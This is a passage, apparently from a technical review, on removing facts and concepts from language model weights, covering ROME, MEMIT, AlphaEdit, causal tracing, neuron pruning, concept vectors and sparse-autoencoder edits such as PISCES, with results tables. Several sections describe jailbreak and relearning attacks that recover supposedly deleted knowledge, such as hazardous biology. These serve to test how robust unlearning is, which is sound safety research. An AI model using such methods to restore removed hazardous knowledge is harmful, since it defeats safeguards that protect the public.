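| Key | ROME | MEMIT | Exact blanking, (1, 0) protected | AlphaEdit, (1, 0) protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), the target | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 |
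| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.35 |

When the target overlaps strongly with protected keys, the developer must accept either a larger disturbance elsewhere or an incomplete deletion. This is likely with hazardous knowledge, because the harmless biology that a developer most wants to protect is also the closest to the target.

Using only two dimensions exaggerates the problem, because real keys have thousands of entries and two unrelated ones may hardly overlap. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues from this that AlphaEdit's projection is redundant, since a new subject's key is already nearly at a right angle to the keys of other subjects. That may hold for a typical pair, but *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports that the overlaps in real models have a heavy-tailed distribution centred on zero, so most are tiny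 and a few are large. The large overlaps cause the problem, and Meng and colleagues expect the keys of subjects that share a property, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, to be closer together than those of random subjects.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the proof. Eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free. Protected keys have small components in these directions, so each edit slightly disturbs their outputs. *BetaEdit* (2026) tracked this disturbance in Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits and found that it kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the sample of facts from which the developer computed P. The study reproduced the original editing scores, but performance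 declined after about 5,000 edits.

### Choosing what to write in place of the fact

The new value in these formulas doesn't have to represent a new fact. A developer can therefore turn an overwriting method into a deleting one by keeping the matrix calculation and changing the goal of the search for v*.

The simplest goal for an edit is to make the model refuse to answer. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat unlearning as an edit that changes the answer to "I don't know", reasoning that a model that had never seen the fact would also express ignorance. They have the model write a separate refusal for each question that mentions the question's subject, because stock phrases generalised less well. Refusals also have an advantage over ordinary edits because many questions can share one. Li and colleagues join several questions into one long question and edit the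 model to answer it with a shared refusal, which lets ROME and MEMIT handle more deletions.

Patil and colleagues tested four other goals. The first was to make the model reply with the meaningless word "dummy", which worked better in their tests than "I don't know". The second was to make it give a false answer, which they included only for comparison because wrong answers to sensitive questions are undesirable. The third was to minimise the probability of the true answer without specifying a replacement. The fourth was to make the next-token probabilities as even as possible, both at the output and at several intermediate layers, where the logit lens was used to read them.

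They deleted facts from GPT-J with each goal and used the logit lens to collect 20 candidate answers from the intermediate layers. The table gives the percentage of deleted facts for which the true answer was among the 20. CounterFact is a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits that replace true answers with false ones.

| Goal of the edit | ROME, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, CounterFact | MEMIT, zsRE |
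|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless reply | 37 | 37 | 67 | 89 |
| False answer | 99 | 21 | 99 | 90 |
| Low probability for the true answer | 22 | 41 | 39 | 43 |
| Even probabilities at several layers | 2 | 3 | 34 | 40 |

All of these edits preserve whatever the other feed-forward layers contributed to the answer, and the edited matrix still behaves as before on keys that do not overlap with k*. What happens to the old answer at k* depends on the goal of the edit.

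An edit towards a refusal, a meaningless reply or a false answer only has to make the new words score higher than the old answer. It does not have to remove the old answer's support inside the model, which would explain why that answer often remained detectable in intermediate layers. The very large difference between the two datasets under ROME suggests that how much of the old answer survives depends heavily on the facts and prompts.

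Minimising the true answer's probability targets the answer directly, and can do so in two ways. The search may find a v* without the part that supported "Paris", or one that suppresses "Paris" strongly enough to cancel support from other layers. The second kind of edit still encodes the answer in the weights, because it suppresses "Paris" specifically. If the edited model ranked Paris far below every other city, an attacker could identify the answer from its low rank. Patil and colleagues used a related clue in another attack, which collected tokens whose probability rose or fell sharply from one layer to the next.

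An edit that aims to make all answers equally probable comes closest to leaving the model with an uninformative answer. With ROME, this goal nearly eliminated what the logit lens could find. It worked much less well with MEMIT, which Patil and colleagues suggest may be because MEMIT's edits were weaker. The goal also applies only to the prompt used in the edit, and rephrased questions still recovered a substantial share of the facts.

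### Deleting without a replacement

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, object to replacement answers because mapping a fact to a refusal stores a new association, which takes up some of the model's limited capacity. They instead seek the matrix the layer would contain if the unwanted association had never been there. In the key-value view of memory, this means removing the unwanted keys K_w and their values V_w from the stored pairs and refitting W to the rest, which resembles retraining without the forget set but for only one matrix.

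Nobody knows the original key-value pairs, and many different sets of them could have led to the same trained matrix W. Wang and colleagues can estimate KKᵀ from ordinary text, as MEMIT does, but they cannot recover the values.

Even with the values, the refit might delete nothing. By the least-squares formula, the change from removing the unwanted pairs is proportional to V_w − WK_w, the layer's error on them. If the layer stores those pairs perfectly, the error is zero and the matrix does not change. In the two-neuron example, suppose the layer has stored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), each with itself as the value. Refitting without the third pair gives the identity matrix, which still returns (0.8, 0.6) for that key because the other two pairs imply it. A language model may similarly reconstruct deleted knowledge from what it has kept.

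Wang and colleagues therefore use a substitute, which they call LAW. It searches for the change Δ that moves the outputs on the unwanted keys as far as possible, while limiting the movement on ordinary keys:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

The search's result depends on where it starts. After a search from a random start, GPT-2 XL could still answer 88% of the zsRE facts it had known. Wang and colleagues start from a MEMIT edit that replaces each answer with the end-of-text marker, then allow about 10% more disturbance to ordinary keys. Before each layer, they check which facts the model still knows and continue only with those.

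LAW also takes its keys from a different token. For the prompt "ChatGPT is developed by", it uses the activations at "by", where the model has processed both the subject and the relation. This may make the deletion narrower than ROME's, which affects everything the layer contributes about a subject, but it probably ties the deletion more closely to the prompt's wording.

Before the deletion, GPT-2 XL could answer correctly for 3,680 of the CounterFact facts. It still gave the old answer for 10.9% of them after LAW and 19.3% after the MEMIT edit alone. In a larger test, Wang and colleagues tried to remove 40,182 Wikipedia facts that GPT-J could answer correctly. About 14% remained after LAW and 25% after MEMIT, but LAW reduced reasoning ability slightly more.

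These results concern only the text the model generates: Wang and colleagues checked whether the old answer appeared in ten generated tokens. The objective rewards distance from the matrix's old output, but a distant output can still carry the same information. For example, changing an output of (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.8, −0.6) moves it twice as far as changing it to zero, but flipping the sign recovers the old value completely.

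The replies after LAW also show how hard it is to blank a fact. The edited GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about the citizenship of Magnus Carlsen, a Norwegian chess player, with "Denmark". It answered another question with "None" and a third with nonsense. Wang and colleagues accept that the answers are arbitrary and suggest training the model afterwards to say "I don't know".

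## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit

ROME and its successors rewrite particular layers, which a developer has to choose before making an edit. Meng and colleagues based their choice on causal tracing, which hides the subject of a prompt from the model and then checks which internal states bring the answer back. Later experiments give little support to the idea that a developer could use tracing to find where a model stores a dangerous fact and delete it there.

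### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the state of the residual stream at every token and layer.

2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

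3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved clean state back at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

The tracing effect of that state is the part of the answer's probability that returns:

effect = P(answer | noise, one state restored) − P(answer | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.5, that state's effect would be 0.499. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer maps where the model carries information about the answer.

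Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. They also restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention separately at that token. The effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and was only 1.6 for attention.

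Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state while freezing the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in the subject's name and add what the model knows about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

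The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recall differ between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recall at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models. Editing only the feed-forward layers could miss much of what such a model uses to recall a fact.

### Tracing compared with edit success

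The maps of Meng and colleagues are averages, but a developer needs to know where to edit one particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they computed a tracing effect at each layer, scaled so that 1 means full recovery of the answer. They restored five adjacent layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output usually has little effect. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some of these peaks were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

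They then used ROME to write a false answer at each of nine layers between 1 and 28. The rewrite score measures how much the false answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer should have been easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

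A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results at layer 28. The score for rephrased prompts was less predictable from the layer, but even there tracing raised the share of variation explained only from 27.9% to 30.3%.

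Hase and colleagues also considered that tracing might better predict editing success on tasks other than writing a false answer. They tried four other tasks, including erasure, with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of variation in rewrite scores that each regression explained.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Layer alone, ROME | Layer and tracing, ROME | Largest gain from tracing, any method |
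|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noised prompt produced | 29.4 | 31.0 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Lower the true answer's probability | 85.7 | 85.8 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Raise the true answer's probability | 88.0 | 88.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer despite the noise | 42.2 | 42.5 | 3.2 |

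Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the set-up of tracing and has no practical use. It hardly helped with erasure.

Tracing still added only 0.2 points when Hase and colleagues looked at just the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so facts being spread across every layer probably doesn't explain why tracing helps so little. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for questions from zsRE, and for a different locating method that sets activations to zero. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

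### How an edit works in the wrong place

Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so one layer can outweigh another. Suppose layers 16 to 20 of a model together add 6 points to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads to an extra 10 points for "Paris". If the two cities would otherwise score the same, "Paris" now scores 4 points higher, even though the later layers are unchanged and still add their 6 points for "Seattle".

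Hase and colleagues propose one such explanation, that an edit at one layer overrides what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test.

Overriding is often good enough for correcting a fact, because users only need the model to give the new answer to the prompts they type. For deletion, the 6 points that remain are the problem, because an attacker who reverses the edit at layer 6, or finds a wording that the edit does not affect, gets "Seattle" back.

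The erasure experiment cannot distinguish cancelling a stored fact from removing it, because Hase and colleagues measured how far the true answer's probability fell. They found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit to lower that probability. They did not test whether an edit at a layer with a large tracing effect leaves less of the fact behind.

Their result also undermines a common way of confirming where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues had found that edits generalise best, on average, around the middle layers that tracing pointed to, and took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. If edits also succeed at layers with no sign of the fact, a successful edit is weak evidence of what the layer stored.

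### Locating the lookup step

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, blame the failure on how tracing chooses its targets. They divide recall into two steps, lookup and extraction. When a model processes an athlete's name, early feed-forward layers look up facts about that person, including the sport, and add them to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output tend to select the ones used for extraction. Editing those components blocks one way of expressing the fact, but the model still looks it up and may extract it differently when the prompt format changes.

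To find the lookup step, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the feed-forward layers in those ranges. CounterFact answers are too varied for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the feed-forward layers that supply those components with information.

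They fine-tuned only the chosen components. In one test, the models had to unlearn the sport of every basketball player in a dataset of 1,567 athletes while retaining the sports of the baseball and American football players. The next table gives the percentage of basketball players whose sport the model still got right, on the training prompt and in a multiple-choice format, and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of tracing.

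| Components trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After training on the components that attribution patching chose, the model failed on the familiar prompt but retained most of the answers. Training the lookup layers worked far better. However, the task is lenient because every unwanted answer is "basketball". A model that avoided that word would score zero without losing any information about the players. Random guessing among the four sports offered would score 25%, so the 11% score may partly reflect avoidance.

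A harder task assigned wrong sports to 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other set of components. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also did best on multiple-choice questions, and they did best on rephrased prompts when the models learned all the edits together.

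To test relearning, Guo and colleagues followed Deeb and Roger in retraining the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and then questioning it about the other half. Accuracy on the second half rose to as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would be right a third of the time, so neither figure gives the share of facts that survived. The gap between them is still good evidence that editing the lookup layers did more damage to the stored facts.

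The evidence that locating facts helps at all is weaker. On the relearning test, training the whole model, all feed-forward layers or even random components was competitive with training the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7% accuracy, whichever components had been trained, so the relearning attack was too weak to show which choice worked better.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal and that tracing is a poor way to choose the layer. Guo and colleagues chose one group of layers for a whole set of facts and did not try to predict the best layer for each fact.

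### Private data and memorised text

Researchers still use tracing for unlearning. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) describes an entry to a contest whose organisers had trained two OLMo models on texts that included invented personal details. Agrawal and Huang traced 125 questions about items such as social security numbers and found the largest effects in layers 0 to 5. They then froze the layers above and trained those six to raise the error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The entry came second among the 1-billion-parameter models.

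On the 7-billion-parameter model, the method removed the targeted answers well, but the MMLU score fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a separate comparison, the model could answer 34% of the retain-set questions after training all the layers, against 95% after training only layers 0 to 5. Training fewer layers therefore helped, but Agrawal and Huang did not compare layers 0 to 5 with another block of six, so the result does not show that tracing found the right layers.

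They recommend training only the feed-forward parts of those layers, which lowered MMLU scores the least. After that training, an attack for detecting whether a text was in the training data was still right 99% of the time.

Verbatim text allows a different kind of search. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, look for the positions in a text where recall occurs. They compare the model with a reference model that knows the same subject but has seen less of the text in question. For the token xₜ at position t, the signal is

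ωₜ = log P_model(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log P_reference(xₜ | earlier tokens)

In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", a model predicts "is" whether or not it was trained on the sentence, so the signal there is near zero. Only a model trained on the sentence predicts the digits, so the signal on them is large. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions with the largest signal accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal.

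Zhang and colleagues checked their method by comparing models trained with and without particular sequences, which shows where exposure actually raised the probability. The signal from a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models identified the most affected positions in a separate 6.9-billion-parameter pair with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence without the comparison to a reference model scored 0.48.

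They use the signal to fit a correction that acts while the model generates text. At one layer, the method measures how far the residual stream points along certain directions and subtracts a vector if the measurement passes a threshold. Positions below the threshold are unchanged, which helps preserve normal output. But the weights stay the same, so the method only suppresses the text, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the correction. Knowing that recall happens at the digits also does not show which weights hold the number.

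### What a locating method would have to predict

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether all these methods fail only because they find the wrong weights. They chose where the facts would be stored by training two models on facts about fictitious authors and letting the forget set, the facts to be unlearned, change only a random 10% of the value vectors. They then applied four unlearning methods, either to those value vectors or to a different random 10%. The balance between forgetting and retention was about the same, and none of the differences was statistically significant. By this measure, knowing exactly where the facts were stored did not help, but the measure covers only the model's outputs, which overriding can change from almost anywhere in the model.

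In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented people's details, confining the details of each of six groups of people to the group's own random 5% of most of the model's weights. They then measured whether unlearning methods made their largest changes to the right weights, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit scored 0.50, and SimNPO, which trains against the unwanted answers, scored about 0.515. A simple method given the true locations scored about 0.91. The study also added a relearning attack, which fine-tuned the models further on other people's details. After the attack, the method given the true locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than SimNPO for phone and driver's licence numbers.

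The email result suggests that editing the right location matters more for making a deletion last than for making it appear to work. The result is not conclusive, because the informed method and SimNPO also used different training objectives. A fairer test would apply the same objective to the true weights and to an equal number of random ones, then attack both models. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training may not confine a memory to any small set of weights.

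To guide removal, a locating method should predict, before any edit, how much of an individual fact an attack will still recover if a developer edits the chosen weights. Editing those weights should remove the fact better than editing the same number of random weights or training the whole model. The method also needs to find every place that can supply the answer, including attention layers and embeddings, because one missed place could be enough to restore the fact.

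## Removing a whole concept from neurons and features

Hazardous knowledge usually consists of many facts. A model's knowledge of uranium enrichment might include isotope properties, centrifuge design and the order of the steps, and the weights may store each fact in several places. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit need a prompt and a target for every fact they change. A developer who used them to remove the whole subject would first have to list everything the model knows about it.

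### Listing every fact

The list of facts to edit is long even for a harmless subject. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used MEMIT to remove concepts such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They took an average of 47.3 facts per concept from the public database Wikidata and turned them into sentences with 247 templates. Such a database may record who wrote a novel but not its plot, so the list probably covers only part of the information stored in the model.

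Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, object to editing as a general remedy for false or outdated facts. They estimate from the number of Wikidata entries that there are over 100 million notable facts, and argue that new ones appear faster than anyone could edit them in. Developers who edit only the facts they consider important introduce a bias. Obscure facts are at particular risk because edits to other facts can change them by accident and testers are unlikely to check them. Edits should also carry over to related facts, so a model edited to state that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also state that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Keeping all these related facts consistent is computationally hard even for systems that store facts as explicit logical statements. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) returns to the objection and concludes from later experiments that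 direct editing is neither effective nor reliable for keeping models up to date.

Part of this objection matters less for deletion, because a developer removing one subject does not need to keep the model's facts up to date. The point about consequences matters more, because related facts that nobody listed may let the model reconstruct a deleted one. Pinter and Elhadad would rather keep facts in an external store and have the model retrieve them from there, but this does not remove what is already stored in the weights. They are also more favourable to concept erasure, which removes a general attribute such as gender from a model's internal vectors, because developers can define its scope in advance and measure the result. Several later methods also target whole concepts, but these are subjects rather than attributes.

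### Pruning neurons by relative importance

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, replace the list of facts with two samples of text, one that exercises the unwanted ability and one that exercises the abilities to keep. They score each neuron n by how strongly it fires on the first sample compared with the second:

score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

Here I is the neuron's average absolute activation on a sample, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method deletes the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons by setting the weights into and out of them to zero, then recalculates the scores and repeats. Recalculating helps because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

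The main test was to remove the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, an older open model, pruning could cut accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code was cut by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Hazardous biology may be similarly hard to separate from ordinary biology.

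Pruning feed-forward neurons often removed an ability more selectively than pruning attention neurons. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons in OPT-1.3B, accuracy on code fell by up to 59.6 points more than accuracy on general text, compared with up to 28.4 points more when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B the two figures were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that OPT's neurons were more specialised because its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, and Pythia's did not. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation.

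The score depends on when a neuron fires, not on what its value vector adds. Suppose one neuron's average activation is 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text, while another's is 3 on code and 1.5 on general text. The first scores 3 and the second scores 2, so the first is pruned first, even if the second contributes far more to the code the model writes. Pruning also deletes a neuron completely. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found would be kept only if the retained text included enough passages like the one about the Gospel.

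Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether fine-tuning restored the ability, because of the cost. They also did not determine whether the pruned models lost their knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

### Value vectors tied to one concept

Hong and colleagues make a much smaller edit, to a single value vector. Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. Sometimes the highest-scoring tokens share an obvious subject, and Hong and colleagues call such a vector a concept vector. For one concept vector in layer 20 of Llama 2, these tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand".

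To build a benchmark called ConceptVectors, researchers searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, each of which has 352,256 value vectors. They used a simple score to discard 30% of the vectors in each layer, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed a concept, and checked the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and left the other answers similar. This left 285 vectors, all in the middle and upper layers.

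Their own edit, Needle, adds noise to the concept vector and then trains only that vector against text about the concept. The table compares Needle with other methods on Llama 2. Token overlap measures how many of the concept vector's top tokens survive the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns measure how closely the wording of the model's answers after the edit matches its answers before, where 1 means identical.

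| Method | Token overlap | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (fine-tuning) | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO+KL (fine-tuning) | 0.980 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT, meaningless reply | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, even probabilities | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning changed the answers a great deal but hardly altered the concept vectors. Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses knowledge without erasing it. The measurement is consistent with that, but it covers only one vector per concept, and fine-tuning could have changed other weights that hold the same knowledge. Needle's low overlap is expected, since Needle overwrites the vector that the test measures.

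Needle's effect on the answers was also less selective than the search procedure suggests. Answers about the target concept scored 0.462 and answers about other concepts 0.534. Noise alone had passed a selectivity test, so the extra training may have caused some of the wider damage. The score also falls when a correct answer is reworded, so 0.534 does not mean that nearly half the answers became wrong.

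Hong and colleagues got more encouraging results in a second experiment, which tried jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) on ten concepts with little overlap. Under these prompts, the average activation of the concept vectors in a fine-tuned Llama model rose from 2.14 to as much as 3.14, which shows that the model could still use the vectors. Activation rose by a similar amount in the original model, from 2.50 to 3.58, so the prompts were not specifically undoing the unlearning. At settings that kept scores for answers about other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8, the Needle model's answers about the target concepts scored no more than 0.05 under jailbreaks. The other methods leaked considerably more when they preserved other concepts equally well.

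Hong and colleagues chose these concepts because each had a clear and influential vector, which makes them the easiest cases. About one value vector in 2,500 qualified. The researchers describe Needle's performance as effectively an upper bound for their benchmark and note that other parameters probably encode the same concepts. A dangerous subject may have no clear and influential vector, and if its facts are as spread out as those Shone and Dunlap tested, deleting one vector would seldom be enough to remove it.

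### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder might help remove subjects spread over many neurons. Its encoder turns an activation vector into strengths for thousands of features, with most strengths near zero. Its decoder approximates the original activation by adding up one vector per feature, each scaled by that feature's strength. If one feature represents a subject, a developer can change that feature wherever it occurs, including in neurons that also respond to unrelated things.

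The first methods of this kind changed features while the model was running. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) looked for features that fire often on text related to bioweapons and rarely on other biology text. Their strongest method changed a feature associated with refusal whenever one of the ten chosen features fired in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, while accuracy on a set of unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights can remove this step. To make the change permanent, *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the weights to suppress its chosen features.

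In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) edit the value vectors directly, without fine-tuning. Their method, PISCES, has five steps.

1. Decompose the value vectors. PISCES multiplies each value vector vᵢ by the encoder matrix, which gives a strength mᵢ,f for every feature f. The autoencoder learned from the outputs of feed-forward layers, and these outputs are sums of value vectors, so it should also suit the value vectors themselves.

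2. Choose the concept's features. PISCES multiplies each feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix and looks for words related to the concept among the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. A person then checks the candidates. For Greek culture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept a feature with the tokens "Greek", "Greeks" and "griech", and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians" and "Egyptians". They also dropped any feature whose removal badly hurt general knowledge.

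3. Select the value vectors to edit. Let Mf be the greatest strength of feature f in any value vector. PISCES edits only the vectors in which the strength is at least τMf, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

4. Make the feature negative. In each selected vector, PISCES replaces the strength with −μMf and leaves the other features alone. It reverses the sign where necessary, because some neurons usually have negative activations on text about the concept.

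5. Rebuild and replace. The decoder turns the altered strengths back into a vector, which takes the place of vᵢ in the model.

Suppose the greatest strength of a Harry Potter feature is 2, with τ = 0.5 and μ = 10. A value vector with a strength of 1.4 is above the threshold of 1, so its new strength is −20. A vector with a strength of 0.8 stays as it is.

The edited vectors therefore push strongly against the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched over values of μ from 4 to 50, so even the lowest value set the feature to four times its original maximum strength, in the opposite direction. This can cancel support for the concept from vectors that PISCES did not edit, but it also makes the edit partly suppression. Setting the strength to zero would be closer to removal. As with edits that push down one particular answer, the large negative values could also help an attacker identify the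 target.

### PISCES compared with other methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium. They compared it with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM. On the unwanted text, RMU disrupts the model's internal states, while ELM changes its output probabilities. For each concept, they tried 100 settings of each method and chose the best using separate validation questions.

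The next table shows results as percentages of the unedited model's scores. Target accuracy comes from 50 open-ended questions per concept. The similar-domain questions cover related subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target is Harry Potter. Coherence measures how well the model follows everyday instructions in fluent text. The last column comes from a relearning test, based on Deeb and Roger's, that uses text about the concept but excludes sentences that might contain the answers.

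| Model | Method | Target accuracy (lower is better) | Similar domain | MMLU | Coherence | Target accuracy after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
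| Gemma-2-2B-it | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-it | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

The clearest result is that editing facts one by one is a poor way to remove a concept. On Gemma, MEMIT lowered target accuracy almost as far as PISCES but severely damaged other abilities, leaving the model with 57% of its original MMLU score. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports a score of 54.2% for unedited Gemma, so the edited model would score about 31%, not far above guessing. AlphaEdit did similar damage to Gemma, and on Llama it left nearly three-quarters of the target accuracy.

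PISCES's advantage over fine-tuning is smaller before relearning. On Gemma, it preserved knowledge of neighbouring subjects much better than ELM and somewhat better than RMU. On Llama, its scores before relearning were almost the same as RMU's, with differences in target and similar-domain accuracy well within the margins of error.

After relearning, target accuracy was about 28 points lower with PISCES than with RMU on both models. MEMIT did as well as PISCES on Gemma, but that may be because the damaged model had trouble learning anything. Models edited with PISCES still regained a lot of target accuracy. Llama's rose from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

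The target questions were all open-ended, which probably favours PISCES. Two of its developers, Suslik and Geva, later left it out of a main comparison because it was bad at removing knowledge in multiple-choice tests, and Suslik and colleagues describe it as suppressing output in open-ended text. Some of the edited Gemma model's answers fit this description. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked it for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, it answered "Lionel" instead of "Lucius". When asked where on a golf course the ball must go, it named the pocket of a pool table.

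### Clean features and reconstruction errors

PISCES can remove only what the autoencoder represents as a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated whether each chosen feature matched the target concept or a different, usually broader one. The table gives their results for each concept on Gemma. All but the first two columns of figures are again percentages of the unedited model's scores.

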